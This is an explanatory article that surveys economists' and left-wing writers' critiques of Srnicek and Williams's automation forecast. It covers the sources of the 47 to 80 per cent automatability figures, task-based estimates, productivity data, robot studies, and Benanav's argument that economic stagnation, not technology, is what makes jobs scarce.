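# Critiques of Nick Srnicek's automation thesis

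## What "Inventing the Future" forecast in 2015

Nick Srnicek's automation thesis is that new technology is removing much of the need for human work, and that the political left should welcome and speed up the change. Srnicek, now a senior lecturer in digital economy at King's College London, and Alex Williams presented it in *Inventing the Future* (2015). In a review for the magazine *Peace News*, Fiorella Lecoutteux (2015) called the pair left-accelerationists, people who believe that expanding technology can move society beyond capitalism. Economists and other left-wing writers soon disputed the forecast. The economic historian Aaron Benanav later argued that jobs were scarce because growth had slowed, and that technology had little to do with it.

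Demand for labour is how much work employers want to hire. When it is low, jobs are scarce and workers have little bargaining power. It depends largely on output growth, the yearly rise in the quantity of goods and services after inflation, and productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per worker or per hour worked. Employment grows by roughly the difference between the two. If output rises by 3 per cent in a year and output per worker by 2 per cent, employment rises by about 1 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent, employment shrinks by about 1 per cent, even though technology is advancing no faster than before. Jobs can therefore become scarce in two ways. Machines may replace workers faster than new jobs appear, which is technological unemployment, or the economy may fall into stagnation, a long period of slow growth in output and investment.

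### From new machines to a surplus population

Srnicek and Williams begin with dependence on wages. Peasants were poor but could feed themselves, whereas most people today have no land and must sell their labour to live. "Surplus population" is a Marxist term for people in this position whom the economy does not steadily employ. Srnicek and Williams apply it to everyone outside waged labour under capitalist conditions of production, including street traders and most other informal workers in poor countries. On the International Labour Organization's strict definition, 201 million people were unemployed, or 5.9 per cent of the world's workforce. A broader measure that Srnicek and Williams cite puts the surplus at 61 per cent of the working-age population. That total also covers people outside the labour force, such as students, so much of it is unrelated to automation.

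Srnicek and Williams blame surplus populations on technology, the continuing eviction of peasants from the land, and the exclusion of women and racial minorities from paid work. Their sources include "Misery and Debt", an essay Benanav wrote with the Endnotes collective in 2010.

Srnicek and Williams accept that machines can create at least as many jobs as they destroy. Cheaper production lowers prices, which can raise sales enough to keep everyone in work. When cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers held steady. Srnicek and Williams argue that technology raises unemployment only if something blocks this recovery. Demand for the cheaper or newer products may grow too slowly, required skills may change faster than people can learn them, or the labour-saving technology may have so many uses that even new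 industries hire few people. Any one of these would be enough, and they saw good reasons to think that several already held.

Srnicek and Williams based their forecast mainly on the growing ability of machines to do non-routine work. Computers had already taken over much routine work, the kind a programmer can write out as a series of steps, and such jobs had fallen from 60 to 40 per cent of the American total in about four decades. They argued that machine learning and better robots could now automate work that nobody could write out that way, such as driving a car, composing a news story or searching legal precedents. They saw this tendency in every function of the economy, from data collection and manufacturing to finance, retail and transport. The previous wave of automation had reduced the share of jobs in the middle of the labour market, and they expected the new one to affect low-paid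 service jobs.

Governments after the Second World War had kept unemployment down through growth. Srnicek and Williams thought strong growth was unlikely to return, though they declined to choose among economists' explanations for its absence. New industries employed only 0.5 per cent of American workers, and the average new business created 40 per cent fewer jobs than its counterpart twenty years earlier. Even the postwar employment record looked better than it was, because it depended on keeping women out of paid work. They concluded that full employment was no longer a credible goal. Slow growth is thus part of their forecast, and Benanav disagrees with them about how much it explains.

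From this diagnosis they drew seven trends that they considered likely:

- Work in rich countries becomes more precarious, as automation and globalisation leave more people competing for each job.
- Jobless recoveries, in which output picks up after a recession and employment does not, become deeper and longer.
- Slums grow, because machines take over low-skilled service work and poor countries lose their chance of factory jobs.
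- Joblessness spreads in the poor districts of rich countries' cities.
- Universities turn further into job training.
- Growth stays slow, so replacement jobs are unlikely to appear.
- Governments rely more on immigration controls, prisons and workfare, which makes people work for their benefits.

Srnicek and Williams cite evidence for some of these forecasts. On jobless recoveries, they cite research by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that over three decades, 92 per cent of the job losses in automatable, mid-skilled work came within a year of the start of a recession. They still call the cause of such recoveries a mystery. On slums, they draw on the economist Dani Rodrik's work on premature deindustrialization. Manufacturing's share of employment in poor countries was starting to fall early, after reaching only 15 to 20 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in earlier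 industrialisers.

Mass unemployment is missing from the list, seemingly on purpose. In their *Juncture* article *The Future Isn't Working*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) called "a decreasing number of good jobs" a more likely outcome. Their example was Britain, where employment was at a record high but two-thirds of the jobs created after the 2008 crisis were in self-employment, which tended to be insecure and badly paid. This forecast is more plausible than one of mass unemployment, but it is harder to test because weak unions or slow growth could produce the same bad jobs without automation.

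### Where "47 to 80 per cent" comes from

Srnicek and Williams cite estimates that between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs are "likely to be automatable" within two decades, a figure that has been repeated more widely than the rest of their argument. A chapter later, they describe the same share of jobs as "capable of being automated". The two ends of the range come from separate studies that measured different things, so the range is not a margin of error.

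The 47 per cent figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study of the American labour market. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates jobs by the abilities they require. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that up-to-date equipment, given enough data, could perform all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

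To extend these labels to the rest, they chose nine O*NET ratings that stood for what machines did badly: perceiving and handling objects, creative work, and dealing with people. They then fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. The model converts each occupation's score, *f*, into a probability that the occupation is automatable:

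P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero means a probability of one half, and higher scores bring the probability closer to one. Frey and Osborne put every occupation with a probability above 0.7 in the high-risk group, and those occupations held 47 per cent of American jobs. That share depends on the cut-off, because an occupation at 0.71 adds all of its workers to the total and one at 0.69 adds none.

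They tested the model by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, a hundred times over with different halves. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. What the test establishes is agreement with the people who did the labelling. Nobody could yet compare the labels with jobs that machines had really taken, so if the experts were too impressed by the technology of 2013, the model would spread their mistake across all 702 occupations. (Economists who later looked at tasks within occupations came out with much lower figures.)

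Frey and Osborne said openly that they had left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and how automation frees workers' time for other tasks. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. Their time horizon was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

The upper end of the range is an even rougher estimate. For *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, Stuart Elliott (2014) reviewed ten years of articles in two magazines on AI and robotics, noting what research systems could do in language, reasoning, vision and movement. He compared these abilities with O*NET's seven-point ability scales and placed the systems at around level 4. Roughly 81 per cent of American jobs required nothing higher. Elliott called the exercise exploratory and its results "only suggestive". He also allowed more time than Srnicek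 and Williams did, writing of "the next few decades" because inventions can take that long to spread from the laboratory to the workplace. Only the line under the headline gives two decades as the forecast period. He thought the remaining fifth of jobs could conceivably expand to employ everyone, but doubted that most people could retrain as doctors, scientists or lawyers quickly enough.

Both ends of the range concern what machines might be able to do, but some of the book's first readers read it as a forecast of how many jobs would be lost. Lecoutteux opened the *Peace News* review by stating that 47 to 80 per cent of jobs "will be lost to automation", and the headline in *Vice* was *How to Welcome the Robots That Will Steal All Our Jobs*. A reviewer in the journal *International Socialism* correctly wrote "could be automated".

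Srnicek and Williams are partly to blame. They write that over 140 million cognitive jobs worldwide "are forecast to be eliminated", and cite Frey and Osborne. On the cited page, Frey and Osborne report an estimate that algorithms *could* substitute for approximately 140 million knowledge workers. Srnicek and Williams are more careful elsewhere. They predict that the new wave of automation "will drastically change" the composition of the labour market, but say only that it will "potentially" bring a significant fall in demand for workers. They give no percentage for either claim.

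### The forecast and the demand

Srnicek and Williams write that the 80 per cent figure is not "a deterministic prediction". They ask readers to treat it as the furthest point that a political project against work could reach, and to measure the project's success against it, which suggests that the figure is a goal.

The project is a form of post-work politics, which tries to reduce people's dependence on jobs rather than create more jobs. It makes four demands. The first is full automation, supported by state investment, higher minimum wages, and research into machines that replace workers. Labour-augmenting technology, which makes workers more productive without replacing them, would get less support. The second is a shorter working week with no loss of pay, preferably through a three-day weekend. The third is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a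 means test or a duty to work. Srnicek and Williams insist that it be enough to live on and that it supplement the welfare state, because a UBI that replaced public services would only create new markets. The fourth is a weaker work ethic, so that people stop measuring a person's worth by their job. In his 2017 talk *Towards a Post-Work World*, Srnicek recast this as a demand for "an ethic of play".

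The book's demands are meant to reinforce one another, and they replace the old left-wing slogan of full employment with "full unemployment". Automation lowers the demand for labour and a shorter week lowers the supply, so hours fall without a large rise in unemployment. People with a UBI can turn down unpleasant jobs. Employers must then pay more for that work, which gives them a reason to buy machines to do it.

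Much of this programme could still make sense if the forecast proved wrong. A basic income might reduce poverty, and a shorter working week might strengthen workers' bargaining position, even without widespread automation. The demand for full automation depends more on the forecast. Srnicek and Williams call it a "utopian demand" and expect people to keep doing work that machines lack the skill for, that people do more cheaply, or that many would want a human to do, such as raising children. But their claim that the programme is feasible is factual, because it rests on tendencies they say are already under way.

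Slow productivity growth was the most awkward fact for the book's forecast. If a machine replaces half the workers in a factory and output stays the same, output per worker doubles. Widespread use of such machines should therefore speed up productivity growth across the economy, but in 2015 that growth had been slowing around the world for a decade. Srnicek and Williams raise this problem and offer three replies.

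Cheap labour plausibly discourages investment, since a firm has little reason to buy a machine when a worker will do the same job for less. But this conflicts with the rest of the theory. In the theory, automation enlarges the surplus population, which pushes wages down, yet lower wages would slow further automation. Srnicek and Williams accept that low wages have this effect and argue that the left should fight for higher pay to speed up automation.

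They also expect a delay, saying that investments in digital technology take five to fifteen years to affect productivity. That would put the effect between 2020 and 2030, counting from the book's publication, so critics can check the forecast.

The reply Srnicek and Williams consider most important is that their case for full automation is mainly "a normative claim rather than a descriptive one": society should automate, whether or not it is doing so. Fewer than 10 per cent of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed any. Poor productivity figures cannot refute a demand, but they can count against the seven trends, which Srnicek and Williams presented as likely but not inevitable. They promised less about the world they hoped would follow. "There is no necessary progression into a post-work world," they wrote, and any such world would have to come through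 political struggle.

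## Objections from economists and other left writers, 2015 to 2020

Most of the economists who disputed the automation forecast were writing about the general prediction that machines would soon do a large share of existing work, rather than about Srnicek and Williams, and some published before *Inventing the Future* came out. Their arguments are still relevant to the book because Srnicek and Williams took their best-known figure from Frey and Osborne. The left-wing critics mostly wrote about the book.

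### The tasks that machines leave to people

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the MIT labour economist David Autor asked why two centuries of labour-saving machinery had left so many people in work. He answered that most jobs combine many tasks, and that automating some of them usually raises the value of the rest. He illustrated this with the O-ring model, in which one bad step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

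If a product takes five steps and each goes right 80 per cent of the time, only about 33 per cent of the products have no defects (0.8⁵). If one worker learns to get their step right 90 per cent of the time, that share rises to 37 per cent. But if machines do the other four steps perfectly, the same improvement raises the share from 80 to 90 per cent. The worker's extra skill then adds ten points instead of four, so an employer has more reason to pay for it.

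Srnicek and Williams had cited the bank tellers who kept their jobs after cash machines arrived. Autor adds that deregulation helped banks open the extra branches that employed them, and that tellers came to spend less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. American banks employed about 550,000 tellers in 2010, up from 500,000 in 1980, though tellers' share of all jobs fell.

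Autor warned against treating the banks as typical. A builder who can use a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses out when excavators arrive. Demand may also grow too slowly to save jobs in the industry that automates. Farming's share of American employment fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000, because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. They spent the savings on other things, and jobs grew in the industries that supplied them.

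Autor's argument works only if machines leave some essential tasks to people, and he disagrees most with Srnicek and Williams about whether they will. Srnicek and Williams expected machine learning to take over much non-routine work. Autor doubted that machines would soon master flexibility, judgement and common sense, and he compared Google's self-driving car to "a train running on invisible tracks". Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service, so his view of the technology is dated. His economic reasoning still applies wherever people keep an essential task, but not to workers whose every task a machine can do more cheaply. Autor accepted that no economic law guarantees everyone a living from work.

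### Counting tasks instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne had judged whole occupations, as if everyone with the same job title did the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked at what individual workers did. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they estimated that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

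Counting by occupation and counting by task can give very different estimates of how many jobs are at risk. Suppose a town has 50 bookkeepers and 50 nurses, and experts judge that machines can do bookkeeping but not nursing. A count by occupation puts 50 of the 100 jobs at risk. But a survey might find that only 10 bookkeepers do nothing but enter figures, while the other 40 also advise clients and settle disputes over bills, and that two nurses spend all day updating records. A count by task then puts 12 jobs at risk. The task count could in principle have been higher than the occupation count, but high-risk occupations contain many jobs that combine tasks machines can do with tasks they can't.

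Even if few jobs can be fully automated, the loss of work may be large. If software takes over half of each person's work in a group of 40 bookkeepers, and clients want no more bookkeeping than before, 20 people can do what 40 did. Half the jobs are lost even though the software is labour-augmenting. The OECD estimate is therefore good evidence that whole occupations will not disappear, but weaker evidence that demand for labour will not fall.

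In 2018 the OECD published a second estimate, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*. It started from Frey and Osborne's expert assessment but applied it to individual jobs in 32 countries, using a survey of adults' skills. It put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, meaning at least a 70 per cent probability of being automatable. The share was a third in Slovakia but only 6 per cent in Norway, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). Across all 32 countries, another 32 per cent of jobs had a probability between 50 and 70 per cent. Altogether, 46 per cent of jobs had at least an even chance of being automatable, so the study is less reassuring than its headline figure suggests.

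### Productivity, policy and industrial robots

Like Frey and Osborne's figure, the OECD estimates concern what machines could do rather than how firms have used them. The American economists Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens therefore looked for signs of automation in economic data. They reasoned that if machines were already replacing workers at a growing rate, productivity and investment should have been growing faster too.

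Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, found the opposite. Their report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, gives these average yearly growth rates for the United States:

| | 1995–2002 | 2002–2007 | 2007–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| All capital investment | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Software investment | 16.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

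Employment was also moving between occupations at only about half the rate of 1940 to 1980.

Wages did not fit the automation thesis either. Investment in new technology grew quickly in the late 1990s, when pay rose for American workers at every level, and slowly after 2002, when most pay stagnated. Mishel and Bivens blamed governments, which had weakened unions and labour standards, opened trade on terms that hurt workers, and tolerated too much unemployment. Baker (2015) had already made a similar case in *The job-killing-robot myth*, where he also blamed the Federal Reserve for fighting inflation at the expense of jobs. Mishel and Bivens thought neither retraining nor a basic income made much sense as a response.

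These figures count against the claim that rapid automation was already under way in 2015. They are weaker evidence about the future, since Srnicek and Williams expected a delay before digital investment raised productivity. The policy explanation may be the more serious challenge, because it attributes the spread of insecure, badly paid jobs to policy rather than new machines.

Mishel and Bivens were responding to a study that did find job losses from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, examined industrial robots, which they defined as reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint or assemble without an operator. They compared American commuting zones, roughly the areas within which people travel to work, between 1990 and 2007. For each zone they calculated its exposure to robots:

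exposure = the sum, over 19 industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the national spread of robots in that industry)

A zone with many car workers thus gets a high score if carmakers across the country install robots, whatever its own factories do.

Foreign competition or some other pressure might lead a struggling industry both to buy robots and to shed workers. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict their spread in America. This isolates the part of the spread that is common to advanced economies, which is more likely to come from better robots. They also controlled for imports from China and Mexico, and checked that the zones most exposed to robots had not been falling behind before 1990. The method cannot rule out a shock that hit the same industries on both continents.

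Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. American firms added about that many robots between 1993 and 2007. According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs in its own commuting zone but 3.3 nationally, because cheaper goods created work elsewhere. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

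Mishel and Bivens accepted the local results in the 2017 version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper but not the national ones. Comparing zones can show that Detroit did worse than a place with few robots, but not how many jobs the country lost, because some of the new jobs may be in the places used for comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore had to use a model to estimate the national effect, and Mishel and Bivens objected that the model assumed full employment in both 1990 and 2007. The national estimate did prove sensitive to assumptions, with the preferred figure falling from 5.6 jobs lost per robot in the 2017 version to 3.3 in the published one.

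Even the highest estimate in 2017, 670,000 jobs lost over 17 years, came to about 40,000 a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that imports from China had eliminated about three times as many jobs as robots had, and they found no similar losses from other information technology. Their study is good evidence that one kind of automation reduced employment in the places most exposed to it, and that other local jobs did not make up the loss. It gives little support to a forecast as large as 47 per cent, and Acemoglu said it did not support the view that robots will take every job.

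### The book's reviewers

Benedict Dellot of the RSA, a British charity that researches social policy, found Srnicek and Williams's account of the coming technology convincing but thought they exaggerated how bad work had become. British unemployment was at a ten-year low. Srnicek and Williams had cited a finding that only 13 per cent of people worldwide felt engaged by their jobs, and Dellot replied with a British survey in which 75 per cent of workers felt loyal to their organisation and 61 per cent felt secure in their job. Low unemployment is weak evidence against a forecast of fewer good jobs. The survey is stronger evidence, though workers can feel loyal to an employer and still be badly paid.

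Chris Newlove (2016) made a related objection from the revolutionary left in *For a right not to work*. He welcomed the book's ambition and thought it largely avoided the belief that technology determines history. But he complained that Srnicek and Williams assumed insecure work was widespread "without much empirical evidence" and wrote off the working class as too weak to change society. Later figures partly support him. Manche and Carbonell (2022), in *Repoliticising the future of work*, note that permanent contracts covered 86.4 per cent of French employees in 2007 and 84.6 per cent in 2017, a small fall for a decade that included a financial crisis. Permanent jobs can still be badly paid, so these figures cover only one part of the claim about bad jobs.

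Owen Hatherley, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, asked where people would make the robots needed for full automation, what they would make them from, and where they would mine the materials. He also found it hard to imagine machines doing care work even in the long run, and said that Srnicek and Williams glossed over the problem. They did exempt some care work from automation, including raising children, but each exemption leaves more work that their programme cannot rely on machines to do.

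Ana Dinerstein and Frederick Harry Pitts, two British-based academics, went further and argued in *A World Beyond Work?* that the left should not base its politics on full automation at all, because economic and practical obstacles make it unlikely to arrive soon. They point to low productivity growth and slow technological advance, and conclude that the left cannot depend on capitalist development to deliver its utopia. Writing as the pandemic spread in 2020, they accepted that it might push some industries to automate faster. They also observed that some leading post-work writers had become less confident about technology.

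Dinerstein and Pitts had made similar criticisms in an earlier article. Helen Hester and Will Stronge (2020), who are sympathetic to post-work politics, accused them of merging *Inventing the Future* with Paul Mason's quite different *Postcapitalism* and treating the two as the whole of post-work thought. This left out the feminist theorist Kathi Weeks, who argued for a basic income and a shorter working week without predicting mass automation. It also made the shorter week look marginal, when it may be the movement's central aim. Hester and Stronge added that writers such as Srnicek and Williams use utopia to set a direction, not to describe a finished society.

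The reply is persuasive as a defence of post-work politics, but it does not rescue the forecast.

Hester and Stronge conceded one criticism, that Srnicek and Williams define work as wage labour and so exclude the unpaid cooking, cleaning and caring that women mostly do. Graziano and Trogal, in *On Domestic Fantasies and Anti-work Politics*, argue that this omission also distorts the book's view of machines. They draw on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's research on household technology in the United States in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. New appliances removed much physical toil but raised expectations. A stove that could cook several dishes at once led families to expect several dishes. The car created new work in driving and shopping, and much of the added labour fell to women.

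Cowan's history shows that a machine can make each task easier without reducing the total hours of work. Srnicek and Williams want automation to produce free time, so they need to explain who would get that time and what would stop standards from rising to fill it. Srnicek later took up this objection with Hester in *After Work*. Paid care raises a separate difficulty. Hester and Stronge cite an estimate by Hester and Srnicek that health, education, food service and similar work would provide 47 per cent of job growth between 2014 and 2024. Much of that work depends on dealing with people, which Frey and Osborne had counted among the things machines did badly.

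### Cheap labour and service work

Jason E. Smith's *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020) offers an explanation for why such jobs survive. *Android paranoia*, a joint review of Smith and Benanav in *Radical Philosophy*, describes Smith's point that jobs with low pay and few formal requirements often involve unpredictable situations and quick, intuitive decisions about other people. A care worker or waiter rarely faces quite the same situation twice, whereas an assembly line repeats the same movements. Smith noted that robots still struggled to fold clothes.

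His economic argument would hold even if the robots improved. Automation tends to affect one sector at a time, and people who lose jobs in car factories look for work in sectors such as logistics. More applicants keep wages low there, which gives employers less reason to buy machines. For example, a £60,000 machine that lasts three years and replaces one worker saves money if the worker costs £25,000 a year, but loses money if the worker costs £18,000. Automation in one industry can therefore delay it in another.

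Smith also pointed out that between 2015 and 2017, American companies spent three-fifths of their net profit on buying back their own shares. This fits his claim that they saw few productive investments worth making, though companies may buy back shares for other reasons.

Smith used the air conditioner to show where workers go when factories need fewer of them. China makes 80 per cent of the world's units, and one company, Gree, makes a third of those for homes. Large factories can produce them with relatively little labour per unit, but people still have to ship them and sell them through many small, scattered shops. Smith concluded that full automation could not prevail in a society that depends on wages, whereas Srnicek and Williams hoped that a fight for higher pay would speed up automation.

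Service work was also central to Srnicek's answer to the charge that fears about automation always prove false. The historical record supports the charge. Autor quotes a 1961 article in *Time* magazine warning that automation might stop the economy from creating enough new jobs, and a US presidential commission concluded a few years later that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". In an interview published in *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (Srnicek and Butler, 2018), Srnicek replied that the manufacturing jobs people had worried about did disappear. Service jobs replaced them, so anyone who looked only at total employment would miss how much work had changed.

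This is a fair reply to people who think the earlier fears had no basis. Srnicek also conceded that new jobs arrived, as Autor and Mishel and Bivens had argued, and shifted the dispute to the quality of those jobs. He again used Britain as his example, and saw a choice between high productivity with high unemployment, and high employment with low productivity and low pay. But he described the lost jobs as "automated (or outsourced)", and moving a factory job abroad does not show that a machine can do it.

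## Aaron Benanav's argument that stagnation, not technology, makes jobs scarce

Aaron Benanav agrees with Srnicek and Williams that the world has too few jobs for the people who depend on them, but he thinks they have the cause wrong. In two essays for *New Left Review* in 2019, which he turned into the book *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argued that jobs had become scarce because economic growth had slowed. He was writing against what he called the automation discourse, a theory that he reduced to four propositions:

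- Advanced machines are already displacing workers, so technological unemployment is rising.
- This displacement is a sign that machines will soon do nearly all work.
- Automation ought to free people from toil, but it could become a nightmare because most people must work to live.
- Only a UBI can prevent a catastrophe of mass unemployment.

Benanav found versions of this theory among Silicon Valley executives, American politicians and liberal economists. He placed Srnicek and Williams on its left wing, among writers who hoped that a basic income would lead out of capitalism. The label fits them loosely, because they mostly forecast a shortage of good jobs and a basic income was only one of their four demands. Benanav acknowledged that they did not consider a post-work world inevitable.

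Benanav described himself as "more sympathetic to the left automation theorists than to their critics". In *Automation and the Future of Work*, an interview with the journal *Notes from Below* that shares its title with his book, Benanav (2020) complained that economists play down how badly the world's labour markets are working. He thought the left-wing writers had at least taken the shortage of jobs seriously and tried to imagine a freer society.

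### Output growth and productivity growth

Benanav uses "automation" only for technology that completely replaces human labour in a job. Switchboard operation is an example, since nobody will hire another operator however many telephone calls people make. The effect of labour-augmenting technology on employment depends instead on how fast output grows. By definition, employment growth equals output growth minus productivity growth, and Benanav uses this accounting identity to measure the effect.

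His main example is French manufacturing, for which he gives these average yearly growth rates:

| | Output | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 2001–2017 | 0.9% | 2.7% | −1.7% |

(The rounded figures in the second row give −1.8 per cent, while Benanav's −1.7 comes from unrounded data.) Productivity growth roughly halved between the two periods, so faster technical change cannot explain why employment went from growing to shrinking. Output growth had fallen much further than productivity growth.

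The United States looked like an exception, since official figures showed manufacturing productivity rising by about 3 per cent a year from 1950. Benanav argued that these figures were too high because statisticians count a faster computer as several computers. By this method, productivity in computers and electronics rose by more than 10 per cent a year between 1987 and 2011, compared with about 2 per cent in the rest of manufacturing.

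Real manufacturing output more than doubled in the United States, France, Germany, Japan and Italy between 1970 and 2017, so production had not simply moved abroad. All five countries still deindustrialized, meaning that manufacturing's share of jobs fell.

Benanav also compares countries to argue that robots are not the main cause of deindustrialization. German and Japanese firms have about 60 per cent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than American firms do. But manufacturing's share of employment fell further in the United States, from 22 to 8 per cent, than in Germany, where it fell from 29 to 17 per cent, or Japan, where it fell from 25 to 15 per cent. He attributes this to robots helping German and Japanese firms take sales from foreign competitors. A comparison of three countries is rough evidence, since they also differ in training, trade and exchange rates. Acemoglu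 and Restrepo, however, found that robots reduced employment within the United States.

### Why growth slowed

Benanav relies on Robert Brenner, an economic historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, to explain the slowdown. Brenner set out his theory of a "long downturn" in 1998. In Brenner's account, the downturn began with duplicated capacity. After the Second World War, Germany and Japan used American technology and cheaper labour to build up industries that the United States already had. South Korea, Taiwan and China later did the same. Benanav summarises the problem in *A Dissipating Glut*: "too many producers are trying to sell in the same markets".

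The least efficient firms may stay open because they cannot recover the money they have already spent on their factories, so producing is worthwhile as long as sales cover wages and materials. If a product costs £100 to make in an existing factory and sells for £105, closing the factory loses £5 on every unit, even though nobody would build a new one for so small a margin. Overcapacity therefore persists, and firms can produce more than markets will absorb at profitable prices. Prices and profits fall, so firms invest less and output grows more slowly. Productivity growth falls less than output growth because each firm still has to cut costs to survive.

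World manufacturing output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by only 1.6 per cent between 2008 and 2014. The financial crisis at the start of the second period exaggerates the contrast, but growth had already fallen to 3.0 per cent a year between 1980 and 2007.

No other sector took over as a source of rapid growth. Workers moved into services, where productivity rises slowly because much of the work takes time with each customer. The economist William Baumol had described this problem in the 1960s. In France, productivity in services rose by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2001 and 2017, and growth in the whole economy fell from 5.1 per cent a year in the postwar boom to 1.2 per cent.

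Benanav still treats technology as a secondary cause of low demand for labour. Fertilisers, new crops and farm machinery cut agriculture's share of Italian employment from 47 per cent in 1950 to under 5 per cent in 2010. Machines that sew clothes or assemble electronics could similarly reduce employment in poor countries' export industries, and people who lose their jobs in a slow economy have fewer other jobs to move into. He thought such machines might be ten or twenty years away, or might never spread widely.

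### Underemployment and basic income

Benanav expects low demand for labour to appear mainly as underemployment, because few people can afford to stay unemployed. Only about a fifth of the world's unemployed are entitled to benefits. The rest take whatever work they can find, mostly in services, where wages make up much of the price and firms can compete by paying less. The unemployment rate can therefore fall while work gets worse. Srnicek and Williams expected much the same labour market, so they and Benanav disagree mainly about its cause.

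Benanav's evidence includes the growth of non-standard jobs, which lack the protections of ordinary employment. *La automatización y el futuro del trabajo -II* (2020), a summary of his second essay from the Mexican university UNAM, reports that between 1985 and 2013 the share of such jobs rose from 21 to 34 per cent in France, from 25 to 39 per cent in Germany and from 29 to 40 per cent in Italy. These increases are large, but they are an imprecise measure of underemployment because the category usually includes part-time and self-employed people, some of whom prefer to work that way.

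Benanav's case against a basic income follows from this diagnosis. He argues that cash payments could help if machines were producing abundance and the main problem were sharing it out, but that in a stagnant economy a larger share for workers comes out of profits. Owners can respond by refusing to invest, which is known as a capital strike. A small basic income would leave inequality in place, and one large enough to free people from work would provoke a capital strike. The left would therefore also need a way to take control of investment, such as Sweden's Meidner Plan, which would have gradually transferred company ownership to society. Its supporters abandoned it in the 1970s under the threat of disinvestment. Benanav instead proposes a post-scarcity society that does not depend on full automation. People would share the necessary work, have a right to essentials such as housing, healthcare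 and education, and be free to spend the rest of their time as they chose. A basic income could be part of such a society, but he doubts that it would lead there.

Gopal Balakrishnan (2022), in *Swan Song of the Ultraleft*, a hostile review of the book, replied that the same reasoning would rule out asking for higher wages, since workers strong enough to threaten capital could abolish the wage system instead. Many people also support a basic income without expecting mass automation, so disproving the forecast does not show that the demand is wrong. Balakrishnan thought the alternative was impossible on Benanav's own terms, because scattered, insecure workers have no obvious way to take control of production. Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora (2020), in *The division of labour in the techno-populist age*, accept Benanav's account of stagnation and his case against a basic income but share some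 of this doubt. Writing for a roundtable organised by Verso, the book's publisher, they observed that the unions, parties and associations through which people might agree on common needs had been declining for thirty years.

### Testing the identity

Balakrishnan's main economic complaint is that Benanav's equation contains no mechanism. Productivity and output are not independent, because higher productivity lowers prices and lower prices raise sales. Suppose that firms pass all their savings on to customers, and that each 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by *e* per cent. If *P* is productivity growth and *a* is the growth in sales from every other cause, then:

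output growth = a + eP

employment growth = a + (e − 1)P

Benanav's French figures for 2001 to 2017 put productivity growth (*P*) at 2.7 per cent a year and output growth at 0.9 per cent. These figures fit more than one value of *e*, the number of points that each point of productivity growth adds to output growth. If *e* is 1, then *a*, the output growth that would occur without any productivity growth, must be −1.8 per cent, and employment would have fallen by 1.8 per cent a year whatever happened to productivity. Technology then accounts for none of the job losses. If *e* is 0.5, *a* is only −0.45 per cent. Employment would then have fallen by 0.45 per cent a year without any productivity growth, so technology accounts for three-quarters of the job losses.

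Benanav recognized that prices mattered, noting that until the 1960s, manufacturing jobs grew fastest in the industries that innovated fastest, because their prices fell most. His figures establish that an acceleration in productivity did not cause deindustrialization in France, but showing that technology was only a secondary cause would take evidence about how customers respond to lower prices. Srnicek and Williams had also named slow-growing demand as one reason workers displaced by machines might not find new jobs, so the two accounts are closer than Benanav suggests.

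The British socialist group Workers' Liberty objected that nobody can predict from past trends in the world economy how a technology will spread or affect employment. Its review also criticised Benanav's book for discussing hardly any technology. French productivity figures can be evidence against a claim that automation was already speeding up, but they can't be used to predict what machines will be able to do in ten years. Benanav accepted that a breakthrough could come at any time.

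### The dispute over overcapacity

Other critics rejected the theory that Benanav had borrowed from Robert Brenner. In *Robert Brenner's Unprofitable Theory of Global Stagnation*, published in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Seth Ackerman (2023) argued that Brenner blamed low profits on too much investment and then blamed stagnation on too little. Ackerman argued that decades of low investment should have eliminated the excess capacity. He also pointed out that cheap manufactured goods lower costs for the industries that buy them, which should have raised profits there.

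He doubted that the world economy had stagnated at all. In 70 countries with about 83 per cent of world output, output per person grew by 2.53 per cent a year between 1973 and 2018, above the long-run average of 2 per cent. Growth had been faster between 1948 and 1973, at 3.51 per cent, but that was the best 25-year period since 1870, which made it a poor standard of comparison.

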